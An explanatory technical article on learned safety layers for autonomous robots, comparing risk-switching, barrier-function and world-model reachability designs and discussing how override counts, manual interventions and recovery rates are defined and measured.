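# Learned Safety Layers for Autonomous Robots: Measuring Recovery Rates and Manual Interventions

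## What is a learned safety layer, and what happens when it overrides a robot?

A safety layer is software that checks each command from the program driving a robot before the motors carry it out, and corrects or replaces commands it predicts will lead to danger. In a learned safety layer, the danger estimate, the corrective action, or both come from training on data. Engineers wrote both by hand in older designs. The program that drives the robot toward its task when the safety layer doesn't intervene is called the nominal controller. It may be a classical control program or a trained policy, which is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands.

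Drones and walking robots also use learned safety layers, but a lane-keeping car is the easiest example because both the task and the danger are simple. The car must stay between two lines.

### The control loop

A robot works in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, a program chooses a command, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. The robot-learning survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a robot's actions change what it observes next. A steering mistake, for example, changes the next camera image and so affects the next decision.

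*Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (Sabouri Dodaran, Taheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) describes a model car, about 40 cm long, that has all of these stages. A neural network on the car's main computer finds the lane lines in the camera image, and a conventional control program computes the steering. The program sends the steering command as a number between 0 and 255 to a microcontroller, which converts it into electrical pulses for the steering servo. Distance sensors, a compass and a wheel encoder send their readings in the opposite direction. A safety layer for this car would fit between the control program and the microcontroller.

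Any such layer would be limited by the car's hardware. The twelve distance sensors take about half a second to complete a full sweep, and the computer keeps receiving the old values until a new sweep finishes. A layer that relied on these sensors would sometimes evaluate a command using distances from about half a second earlier.

### Cross-track error and heading error

A lane-keeping layer relies mainly on two measurements. Cross-track error is the sideways distance between the car and the line it should follow, here the center of the lane. Heading error is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction of the lane. The layer needs both because a car close to the center line can still be about to leave the lane if its heading error is large.

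Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, worked out how a steering mistake produces first one error and then the other. Their car is a Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, mirrors included, so a centered car has 0.668 m to spare on each side. A constant steering error makes the heading error grow steadily, and the heading error carries the car sideways. The drift therefore grows with the square of time:

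y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

Here y is the sideways drift, v the speed, T how long the steering error lasts, Δδ the steering error in radians and L the distance between the axles. At the car's speed of 20 mph (about 9 m/s), a steering error of one degree makes the car drift the full 0.668 m in about 1.7 seconds. By then the heading error is about five degrees.

The real margin is smaller, because a car at an angle takes up more of the lane. The hand-written lane-keeping rule in *VLM-CASE* (2026) allows for this by adding the sideways reach of the car's corners. The corners of a 4.7 m car with a heading error of five degrees reach about 20 cm further sideways than if the car pointed straight ahead.

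### One command passes, another does not

Suppose the simulated Tesla had a simple safety layer. (These illustrative numbers come from the formula above and ignore the extra reach of the corners.) Five times a second, the layer predicts how far from the center the car would get during the next second if it held the proposed steering angle. It allows the command if at least 20 cm of the 67 cm budget would remain.

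At one time step, the car is 10 cm left of center and points one degree to the left. The nominal controller outputs a command to steer one degree to the right. The layer predicts that the car will get no farther than about 13 cm from the center, which leaves 54 cm to spare, so it passes the command to the servo unchanged.

Later, a low sun puts the road in shadow and the nominal controller misreads the lane. The car is 40 cm left of center and points three degrees to the left, but the controller proposes to steer straight ahead. The car is still entirely inside the lane, but following this command would put it about 87 cm from the center within a second, well over the line. The layer discards the command and steers five degrees to the right. One time step later, the car runs parallel to the lane, about 45 cm from the center.

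This automatic change to a command is an override, and here it kept the car in its lane. If the nominal controller again proposes to steer straight ahead, the layer now predicts that the car will stay 45 cm off center, with 22 cm to spare, and lets the command pass. The car could continue like this for a long time, safe by the layer's rule but nearly half a meter off center. A layer can therefore prevent a violation without bringing the robot back to normal operation.

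### The three parts of a safety layer

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed many safety layers, which they call "safety filters", and found that designs that look quite different share three parts. A monitor estimates how dangerous the proposed command is. A fallback supplies an action, or a whole control policy, that aims only at safety. A rule decides when the fallback takes over or how far to correct the command. In the example, the monitor is the one-second prediction, the fallback is the turn to the right, and the rule is the 20 cm threshold. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same division in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. They note that most existing layers switch entirely to the fallback, as in the example, whereas their own design blends the two commands gradually.

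The parts listed above depend on each other. As Hsu and colleagues point out, a drone flying toward a wall too fast to stop is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything. A good monitor therefore checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe after the proposed command, which the crude one-second prediction above does not do. As long as the fallback could, the layer can leave the nominal controller alone. A weak fallback forces the layer to override earlier. If the car could only make very gentle turns, the layer would have to override well before the car was 40 cm off center.

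Engineers can train any of these parts or build them by hand, and many systems mix the two:

- *A learned monitor with a hand-built fallback.* *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) pairs a predefined stopping controller with a neural network. The network learns from simulated trials to predict whether the controller can still stop the robot safely.
- *A learned rule with a hand-built fallback.* The design by Cao and colleagues learns how strongly to blend in the safe command, but that command comes from a controller that engineers design with established methods.
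- *A learned fallback.* *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a trained fallback with a hand-written one on simulated lane-keeping. Both kept the vehicle safe in every test. With the trained fallback, however, the typical sideways error fell from 0.97 m to 0.53 m, at some cost in holding the target speed.

In the last comparison, training let the fallback reach safety from more states, so the layer needed to restrict the vehicle less. Training also helps when exact calculation is impractical. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard numerical method for computing the full set of safe states works only for systems with up to about six continuous variables.

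According to the same review, a neural network used as a danger estimator comes with no guarantee, however well it works in practice. Designers can regain some certainty by using the network only as a fallback and simulating its effects before relying on it. The term "learned safety layer" therefore covers systems with very different grounds for trust, so interpreting any test result requires knowing which part the researchers trained.

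### Why a trained policy needs a safety layer

A policy that has already learned to drive can still need a safety layer because its training data may have gaps. Many driving policies learn by imitating recordings of an expert, and a good expert stays near the center of the lane. The recordings therefore contain few examples of a car that is 40 cm off center and pointing the wrong way.

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, explains how a driving policy's errors can build up. The policy is trained on states that the expert visited, but on the road it encounters states that its own commands lead to. A small error moves the car slightly towards states unlike those in its training data, where the next error is more likely and may well be larger. Kieto's policy makes 20 decisions a second, so it has many chances to make such errors. The textbook *An Introduction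 to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the mismatch covariate shift and the result compounding errors.

*DART* (2017) recounts that Ross and Bagnell had earlier traced compounding errors to this gap between the expert's states and the robot's own. Their analysis showed that a policy's total error can grow with the square of the number of decisions, so in the worst case, doubling the length of a drive quadruples the error.

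That is an upper limit, not a forecast. Kieto's own policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned to the lane after leaving it, even though its recordings began at most 25 cm and three degrees off course. But it drove on empty roads, and Kieto presents these results as observations rather than measurements.

The usual remedy is to train the policy on its own mistakes. In a method called DAgger, the policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each state the policy reaches, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this as a standard way to reduce compounding errors, and developers of large driving models still use it. *LaWanle* (2026) applies it to a 382-million-parameter model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The model drives through simulated scenes while a program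 with access to the map labels each state with a path back to the lane. In some runs, the researchers also deliberately knock the car off course in or near a junction to collect more examples of recovery.

This kind of training prevents many failures, but not all of them. *Lao Siji* (2026), which also adapts openpilot, compares a policy trained only on recordings with a final version that also learned from its own driving. In 80 scenes with turns, the car ended up off the road 14 times with the first policy and 6 times with the final version.

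A safety layer is a second line of defense for the cases that remain. It only works if it does not fail in the same situations as the policy, so Gao and colleagues ask that the checking component have sufficiently independent ways of failing. A monitor trained on the same recordings as the policy would be a poor candidate, since it would have just as little data on a car that has drifted 40 cm off center. This seems to be one of the better arguments for building at least part of the layer by hand.

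### Overrides and manual interventions

The safety layer can change a command without human involvement. In a manual intervention, by contrast, a person takes control of the robot, stops it, or picks it up and puts it back on the road. For example, Sabouri Dodaran and colleagues built a car with a button that cuts off the motor, and pressing it to avert a crash would be a manual intervention.

Researchers use the word "intervention" in two ways. Hsu and colleagues mean an automatic change to a command, while Kieto means an act by a human. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also uses the word for human acts, and treats a way for people to intervene, such as an emergency stop, as mandatory for any real-world system that learns by trial and error. A report of "ten interventions" could therefore mean that someone ran after the car ten times, or that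 the system made ten steering corrections lasting a fifth of a second each.

A safety layer's corrections can far outnumber requests for help. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a safety layer on a drone flying through a maze corrected about two fifths of all proposed commands, even after the policy had trained on the full dataset. These corrections were a routine part of flying, and none was a request for help. Adding the layer to a policy trained without one also prevented every collision the researchers had observed.

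Some systems combine automatic recovery and manual intervention in one sequence. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), when no proposed command is safe enough, the robot first tries to stop safely, then to back up to an earlier state, then to find a new plan. It asks a person to take over by remote control only if all of these fail. Under this design, researchers must also report how often the robot reaches each stage alongside its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use.

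A small project shows why both kinds of event need counting. Duckietown (2024), a platform for teaching robotics with miniature cars, describes how the student Jan Steinmüller trained its cars to follow a lane with a safety layer in place. The layer made driving much safer during training, and people had to step in clearly less often. But they still had to watch the cars and sometimes intervene, which interfered with the learning. Duckietown explains that the car could not detect that a person had moved it, so it could receive a reward for an action that had gone wrong.

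A high override rate may mean that the layer is working as intended, that the nominal controller is poor, or that the layer is too cautious. The number of overrides alone can't show which. An evaluation also has to measure how often the robot returns to safety after getting into danger and how often a person still has to step in.

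## How does a safety layer decide when to step in and what to do instead?

How often a safety layer overrides a robot depends on how it tests each command and what it does when a command fails the test. Most learned layers use one of three designs. A risk-switching layer estimates the chance of a violation and hands control to a separate policy when that chance is too high. A barrier-function layer sets a limit on the command and changes the command only as much as the limit requires. A reachability layer calculates how close the robot would come to failure even if it did everything possible to stay safe.

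### Switching on estimated risk

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, designed a layer for robots that learn by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with a numerical reward. Such a robot has to try unfamiliar commands to improve, and some of them will be dangerous. The design therefore splits the work between two policies. The task policy, which is the nominal controller here, pursues only the reward, while the recovery policy pursues only safety. A third network, the safety critic, determines which of the two drives. It estimates the chance of a future violation, such as hitting a wall, if the robot carries out the proposed command and then continues as usual:

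Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state and a is the proposed command. c is 1 if the robot is already violating a constraint and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the possible next states s′ and commands a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives distant violations less weight than near ones. If Q(s, a) exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy's command replaces the proposed one.

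Because of the discount, Q is not quite a probability. Together, γ and ε determine how early the layer can act. For one navigation task, the researchers set γ to 0.8 and ε to 0.3. A violation certain to happen in five steps then scores 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which triggers the recovery policy. The same violation six steps away scores about 0.26, which is too low to trigger it.

The critic needs examples of violations, so the researchers produced some on purpose. For their test on a physical robot, they repeatedly steered the arm toward the nearest obstacle and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which contained a violation. The critic trains on these recordings until the two sides of the formula roughly agree, and the recovery policy learns to pick commands with a low Q. The task policy starts practicing only after this, and all three networks keep learning from then on.

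When the safety layer overrides a command, the task policy's training data pairs the outcome with the command the policy proposed, not the one the robot executed. The policy can then learn what its proposals lead to while the layer is in place. Without this relabeling, the robot rarely completed its task in a simulated test.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of task successes to violations during training. Their six simulated tasks included navigating mazes and lifting a block from among others without toppling any. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best of five earlier methods. The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot found in many research laboratories. Guided only by camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. In this test, Recovery RL's ratio was about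 three times the next best, over three training runs per method.

This ratio combines safety and success, so it cannot show how often the recovery policy worked. A breakdown of the violations is more informative. In the block-lifting task without moving obstacles, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a state the recovery policy could not handle. The researchers point out that its warning could at least have been used to call a human supervisor. On the physical robot, the critic missed every violation, so the recovery policy was not active in any of them and a better one would not have helped.

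### Limiting a command with a barrier function

A safety layer with a barrier function searches for a gentler, safe version of a command, because replacing the command outright is wasteful when such a version exists.

Suppose a car has a cross-track error d of 0.8 m and must stay within 1 m of the center line. A simple barrier function is b = 1 − d, which is positive inside the limit and zero on it. If the car moves outward at a sideways speed u, then b shrinks at the rate u. The barrier rule says that b may shrink no faster than α times its current value, so

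u ≤ α(1 − d)

With α = 1 per second, the limit is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 m/s. If the nominal controller commands 0.5 m/s, the layer cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s. It would leave a command of 0.1 m/s unchanged.

The limit tightens as the car gets closer to the edge. If the nominal controller keeps commanding 0.5 m/s, the car will be 0.93 m from the center after one second and 0.97 m after two. It approaches 1 m but never reaches it. However, the rule does not move the car back to the center.

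The number α controls how early the layer acts. With α = 2, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s can get 0.75 m from the center before the layer slows it down. With α = 1, the layer starts slowing it at 0.5 m, and with α = 0.5, at the center.

The general rule has the same form for any robot whose motion engineers can describe with equations:

choose the u closest to u_nom such that db/dt ≥ −α · b

Here u_nom is the nominal command and db/dt is the rate at which b changes under command u. For a single command such as steering, a short formula gives the answer directly, so the layer needs very little computing power.

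For a real car, the barrier function must include heading error as well as cross-track error. In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) required all four corners of the car to stay inside the lane. They plotted the combinations of heading and sideways position that meet this requirement and fitted an ellipse inside that region. Their barrier function is positive inside the ellipse and zero on its edge.

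This layer has no learned parts. On a test track, a human driver served as the nominal controller and tried to steer out of a 3.5 m lane at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. With α again at 1 per second, the layer kept the car in the lane at all three speeds. It also returned control to the driver without a jump in sideways acceleration.

The car sometimes strayed slightly outside the ellipse because the barrier's mathematical guarantee applies to a model that ignores tire slip, and the real steering responded with some delay. The car stayed in the lane only because the ellipse is smaller than the region that is actually safe. By the researchers' formulas, a car pointing straight ahead leaves the ellipse at 0.60 m from the center but doesn't touch the line until 0.85 m.

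#### Learning the barrier's parameters

A value of α chosen by hand may suit a wide, straight road but be too permissive in a tight bend. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, made the barrier calculation a layer of the neural network, so that the barrier's parameters can adapt to the surroundings. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that this works because one can calculate how a slight change in each parameter would change the corrected command. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, can then adjust α along with the rest of the network.

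In the lane example, suppose an expert driver at d = 0.8 m drifts outward at 0.4 m/s, perhaps to give a cyclist more room, while the layer with α = 1 allows only 0.2 m/s. The limit is α × 0.2 m/s, so training would push α toward 2 in situations like this one, until the layer's output matched the expert's. But if the nominal command is already within the limit, a small change in α doesn't affect the output, and the network learns nothing about α from such cases. The training data must therefore include moments when the layer intervenes.

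Learning α preserves the guarantee, because for any positive α the permitted outward speed falls to zero as the car reaches the limit. Learning the function b would be much riskier, because a training error could make b positive outside the lane.

Another reason to train the controller and the safety layer together is that a barrier added to a finished controller can be shortsighted. A correction that is safe now may have unpredictable effects later, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*. In their numerical experiments, controllers with the safety layer built in performed better than those with a separate one.

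BarrierNet also requires the command to enter the equations of motion linearly, so that doubling the command doubles its effect. The 2023 paper on non-affine systems aimed to remove this restriction. Steering angles don't meet the requirement, so Vörös and colleagues treated the tangent of the steering angle as the command.

### Calculating the worst moment still to come

A barrier function is valid only if the robot can always obey the limit the function sets. The car in the lane example could always do so because it could change its sideways speed instantly. Finding a valid function is much harder for a robot with limited braking and steering. Reachability analysis takes these physical constraints into account from the start.

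It begins with a margin ℓ(s), a number that is negative when the robot has failed. From this it computes a value for each state:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows command a. The value of a state, V, is the lower of the current margin and the best value the robot can reach next. Applied repeatedly, the formula gives the smallest margin along the robot's safest possible path. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

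A car driving toward a wall at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. At 12 m from the wall, the margin is 12 m but the value is only 2 m, because the car will come that close even with full braking. At 8 m, the margin still looks safe, but the value is −2 m, so the car will crash whatever it does.

#### Reachability inside a world model

In its classical form, the method needs equations of motion and a precise definition of failure. Neither exists for a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of candy without spilling it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced both with learned parts. Their layer works on the internal representation of a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given command. They built it in four steps:

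1. *Train the world model.* One network compresses camera images into a latent state, which is a long list of numbers. Another predicts the next latent state for any command. The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings: 1,000 with random motions, 150 in which the robot grasped the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled candy.
2. *Learn what failure looks like.* People labeled the images that showed spilled candy. A classifier learned from these labels to calculate the margin ℓ for any latent state.
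3. *Learn the value.* A reinforcement learning program practiced inside the world model, where a spill costs nothing. It learned both V and a safety policy that keeps V as high as possible.
4. *Check each command.* Fifteen times a second, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed command would lead to. If V is above a threshold there, the command passes. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

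In one sequence from a simulated task with blocks, the robot bumped two blocks hard enough that they later fell over. The value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not register the failure until step 28, when they were down.

The researchers tested the learned safety policy on a simulated car with a single obstacle. They chose 250 starting states from which an exact calculation showed that the car could still avoid the obstacle. The learned policy, which worked from images, succeeded from 240 of them. A version with access to the car's true position succeeded from 246, so relying on images reduced success only slightly in this simple setting.

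On the physical arm, the researchers used a deliberately poor nominal policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. It spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the layer and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs spilled only one piece. The same layer worked with Skittles bags in new colors. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, probably because their bags were stiffer and the world model had learned only how Skittles bags move.

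#### When the world model is wrong

The value is only as reliable as the predictions it is based on. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore also treat unfamiliar latent states as failures. They train several prediction networks and use disagreement among them as a sign that a state is unfamiliar.

But the networks can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks still agreed with one another, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own layer compares each prediction with the latent state inferred from the next camera image. It calculates a radius from the recent errors, then uses the lowest value of V within that radius of the predicted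 state. With this layer, the car began to turn away earlier and avoided the obstacle.

They also carried out 480 runs on a physical arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. With delayed camera images, the best competing layer rescued half as many failing runs as theirs. The extra search roughly doubles the computing time per step, to about 40 milliseconds, and the method has no formal guarantee of safety.

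Another limitation is that the original layer protects against only one kind of failure, fixed during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is operating. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lets the user do this with a written instruction. This layer reduced violations, but it generalized only partly to instructions that were not used in training.

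### How abruptly control changes

Suppose the car in the lane example is still 0.8 m from the center and drifting outward at 0.5 m/s. A switching layer might replace the outward command with one that moves the car back toward the center at 0.3 m/s, an instant change of 0.8 m/s. The barrier function changes the command by only 0.3 m/s.

Cao and colleagues, whose layer blends the two commands, use the formula

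command = (1 − λ) × nominal + λ × safe

where λ rises from 0 to 1 with the estimated risk. At λ = 0.5, the car in the example would move outward at 0.1 m/s. Blending avoids a jump, but it isn't automatically safe. Any λ below 0.375 would leave the car faster than the 0.2 m/s that the barrier function permits.

An abrupt switch can leave a robot safe but stuck. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, investigated why reachability layers on a world model are so prone to abrupt switching. In principle, the layer could use V as a barrier function to find the smallest safe correction, but the classifier behind V learns only "safe" or "failed", so its output jumps between extremes. Nearly all commands therefore get the same high score until the robot is about to fail. V also learns mostly from the safety policy's cautious behavior, so it is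 unreliable for the commands a nominal controller typically proposes.

The researchers fixed the first problem by training the classifier with a penalty on steep changes in its output. For the second, they trained V on data from both policies. Their layer samples thousands of commands and, among those that satisfy the barrier rule, picks the one closest to the nominal command.

In 60 trials of the candy task, the nominal policy on its own lifted the bag without a spill 38% of the time and spilled in the rest. A switching layer prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the robot stalled in all the other trials. The new layer also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

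However, replacing an unsafe command entirely can work better than moving it to the nearest safe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. The policies in those tests learned with the safety layer in place, whereas the candy robot's policy learned by imitation, without one. A sudden switch probably does more harm to a policy trained without the layer, because it takes the robot to states from which the policy never learned to continue. Cao and Bansal give the same explanation for the unfinished runs in their simulations.

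### What each design requires

| | Risk switching | Barrier function | Reachability on a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | What counts as a violation; recordings of violations | Equations of motion; a valid barrier function | Images labeled as safe or failed; recordings that include failures |
| Learned | Risk estimate and recovery policy | Nothing, or parameters such as α | World model, failure classifier, value and safety policy |
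| Basis of any guarantee | No proof for the learned version | The equations match the robot, and it can carry out the corrected command | Exact predictions, margin and value, which training does not provide |
| Change of control | Sudden | Usually gradual | Sudden, unless combined with a barrier rule |

Claims about safety guarantees deserve the most caution. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a hard guarantee requires a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system, including disturbances and measurement errors. They place Recovery RL among the methods with probabilistic guarantees, which may miss some unsafe commands. Even this classification is generous, since Thananjeyan and colleagues, who introduced Recovery RL, left formal guarantees to future work. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy also state that their safety layer has no formal guarantees, because errors in the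 world model, the classifier and the value function can add up.

The barrier function has a clear advantage for lane keeping because the equations of motion are well known at moderate speeds and the danger is easy to define. The other designs become attractive when the robot has to work directly from images or when nobody can define failure.

### Setting the threshold

Every design has a setting, such as ε or α, that controls how cautious the layer is. A stricter setting catches more dangers but also overrides more harmless commands.

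A stricter risk threshold can keep the robot from finishing its task. In their simulated block task, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy also tested a switching layer whose critic follows the same formula as Recovery RL's, running it from 50 starting positions at each of two risk thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced violations from 28% to 22% of runs, but the share of runs in which the robot neither failed nor finished rose from 4% to 70%. Thananjeyan and colleagues had found Recovery RL much less sensitive to the threshold, possibly because their task policy kept learning with the layer in place and could adapt to a stricter setting.

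Engineers can use a method called conformal calibration to set the threshold from data instead of by trial and error. The layer gives a danger score to each of a set of dangerous commands that were not used in training, and the engineers place the threshold so that only a chosen share would pass. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used this method for a simulated ball rolling through a maze with a movable block. They had 598 dangerous commands and wanted to miss at most 2%, so they set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, which would have let ten commands pass.

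The researchers then measured how many safe commands the layer refused at each setting. One version of the layer used the world model's own latent state, and the other used a separate network trained only on safety labels.

| Allowed share of missed dangers | Safe commands refused, world model's latent state | Safe commands refused, separate safety network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
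| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

Reducing the allowed misses from 20% to 2% roughly quadruples needless overrides with the separate network and raises them sevenfold with the world model's latent state. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, engineers have to improve the layer's ability to distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones.

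The 2% limit also holds only on average, for dangers like those in the calibration data, and a robot may encounter other kinds. It applies to each danger separately, so if a drive contained 50 dangers and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss could reach about 64%.

How often danger occurs also matters. About 17% of the commands in the maze data were dangerous. At the 2% setting, the layer with the separate network would correctly refuse about 165 of every 1,000 commands and needlessly refuse about 134. If only 1% of commands were dangerous, as might be true of a competent driver, a layer with the same error rates would make about 10 correct refusals and 159 needless ones. A layer can thus have a high override rate mainly because its nominal controller is good and real dangers are rare.

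A fixed threshold also can't adjust if the layer's estimates get worse during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) updates the threshold continuously. Its layer tracks how often, and by how much, its past values were too optimistic compared with values calculated one step later. It raises the threshold when these errors accumulate, and after enough of them it switches to the safety policy outright. However, both values come from the same learned function, so they can match and still be wrong. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the measured error stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, and the threshold did not adjust in time to prevent the collision.

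## What counts as a recovery, and how is a recovery rate measured?

A recovery rate is the number of recoveries divided by the number of trials that begin in a state that requires recovery. If a car starts 50 trials in such a state and returns to safety in 40 of them, its recovery rate is 80%. The recovery time is the time from the start of a successful trial until the robot reaches safety.

Both figures depend on the starting states, the target region that counts as safe, the time limit, and what counts as a violation on the way. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) observed in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that robot learning papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the starting conditions, the criteria for success or the number of runs.

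### A protocol for a lane-keeping car

In September 2026, Kieto proposed a recovery test for the CARLA simulator that covers all four choices. The car starts 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane's center. It points along the lane, or 15° or 30° to either side of it, which makes 30 starting poses at each location. A trial counts as a recovery if, within five seconds and without a collision, the car comes within 0.5 m of the center line and 5° of the lane's direction and stays there for one second. Kieto had not yet run this test.

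The starts have up to 12 times the sideways offset and 10 times the heading error of anything in the policy's training data. They also vary greatly in difficulty. At 8 m/s, the target speed in Kieto's training recordings, a car 3 m left of center that points 30° to the right moves toward the lane at 4 m/s. If it points 30° to the left, it moves away just as fast, and after a second without steering it would be 7 m off center. An average over all 30 starts would hide this difference, so Kieto proposes reporting the recovery rate and time for each combination of offsets to show where recovery fails.

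The protocol sets the car's position and heading but not its speed. It also leaves unclear whether the one-second hold must end within the five-second limit, so a car that arrives after 4.5 seconds could count as either a recovery or a failure.

### How each choice changes the rate

The choice of starting states can change a recovery rate more than improving the controller would. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a policy to regain control of a skidding car. In their simulator, a virtual plate kicks the rear wheels sideways on a slippery three-lane road, with up to two obstacles 30 to 70 m ahead. The policy recovered in 409 of 500 random trials, or 81.8%. Lee and Kong judged that 87 of the 91 failures were unavoidable for any controller because the obstacles completely blocked the direction of the skid. Without those trials,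 the rate is 409 of 413, or 99.0%.

Both figures describe the same 500 drives. The lower one fairly estimates the recovery rate for random skids of this kind, and the higher one comes closer to measuring the controller's skill. However, Lee and Kong considered only failed trials for exclusion, so each trial they judged should be excluded raises the higher figure.

An overall recovery rate also depends on the mix of situations the robot has to recover from. Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen (2026), in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry*, tested a simulated robot that follows a painted line. They made it lose the line 119 times by removing the paint from its camera view. The robot first turned on the spot to search and, if that failed, drove back to a place where it had seen the line before. It found the line again 103 times, or 86.6%. The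 rate was 91.8% over 49 episodes on a course with narrow turns, where part of the line often stayed in view, and 76.9% over 26 episodes on an oval. If those two counts were swapped and the rate on each course stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 84%.

Target regions differ in their conditions and in how long the robot must meet them. Berntzen and colleagues' robot only has to detect the line in five consecutive camera frames, which takes a quarter of a second. Lee and Kong require the car to keep its sideslip angle below 1° for five seconds. This is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, so it is large in a skid. Kieto requires the car to return to its original lane, which Lee and Kong do not.

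Without a precise definition of success, observers watching the same run can disagree about whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three researchers watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted the run as a failure and one as a success.

A generous time limit makes a recovery test easier to pass. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System in CARLA* (Pahk, Shim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a lane-keeping program could return from fixed offsets of 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 m to either side. A trial succeeded if the car got back to its lane within two minutes and then followed it stably. A car at 30 km/h covers a kilometer in two minutes, so a prompt correction and a long, wandering return would both count as successes.

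Pahk and colleagues tested whether more realistic camera images would help. With the simulator's own images, the car returned from 4 of the 10 starts. With images that a neural network had made to look more like a real road, it returned from 7, according to their results table. Their text lists one of those seven, the start 1.3 m to the left, once as a failure and once as a success.

A test can also fix both the target and the time. The US road-safety agency's standard for electronic stability control (NHTSA, 2014) requires that, one second after a prescribed steering maneuver ends, the car rotate at no more than 35% of its earlier peak rate. For example, a car that peaked at 60° per second must have slowed to 21° per second or less.

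The violation rule matters just as much. Ghalan and colleagues use a strict rule for lane keeping. No part of the car may leave the lane, so their simulated Tesla has only 0.668 m to spare on each side. This rule suits normal driving but not a recovery test with large offsets. If Kieto's protocol used this rule with the same car and lane, every trial would begin with a violation, because the smallest offset is 1 m. Kieto counts only collisions as violations, so a car that drove across a sidewalk on its way back without hitting anything would count as recovered.

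### A definition based on the physics of skidding

In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) criticized earlier work on skidding cars because each team defined recovery differently and tested only a narrow scenario. They wanted a physically based definition and a broad, shared set of starting states. Their controller takes over a car that is already out of control on a straight lane, so it would be the fallback in a safety layer. Its recovery rate covers only what happens after the handover, so it doesn't measure whether a monitor would have detected the danger in time.

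The definition starts from two quantities, the sideslip angle and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. When both are zero, the car drives straight, and small disturbances die out. A steady drift is also a balance, but an unstable one that the driver must maintain with both steering and throttle. From many other states, the car moves further away from any balance unless a controller acts. Ilie and colleagues therefore define recovery as reaching a small region around straight driving:

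| Quantity | Limit | What the limit excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Sideslip angle | 4° | A car that is still sliding |
| Yaw rate | 10° per second | A car that is still rotating |
| Steering angle | 10° | A car that still needs strong steering |
| Rate of change of sideslip | 7 rad/s | A car passing through zero sideslip very fast |
| Rate of change of yaw rate | 17.5 rad/s² | A car passing through zero rotation very fast |
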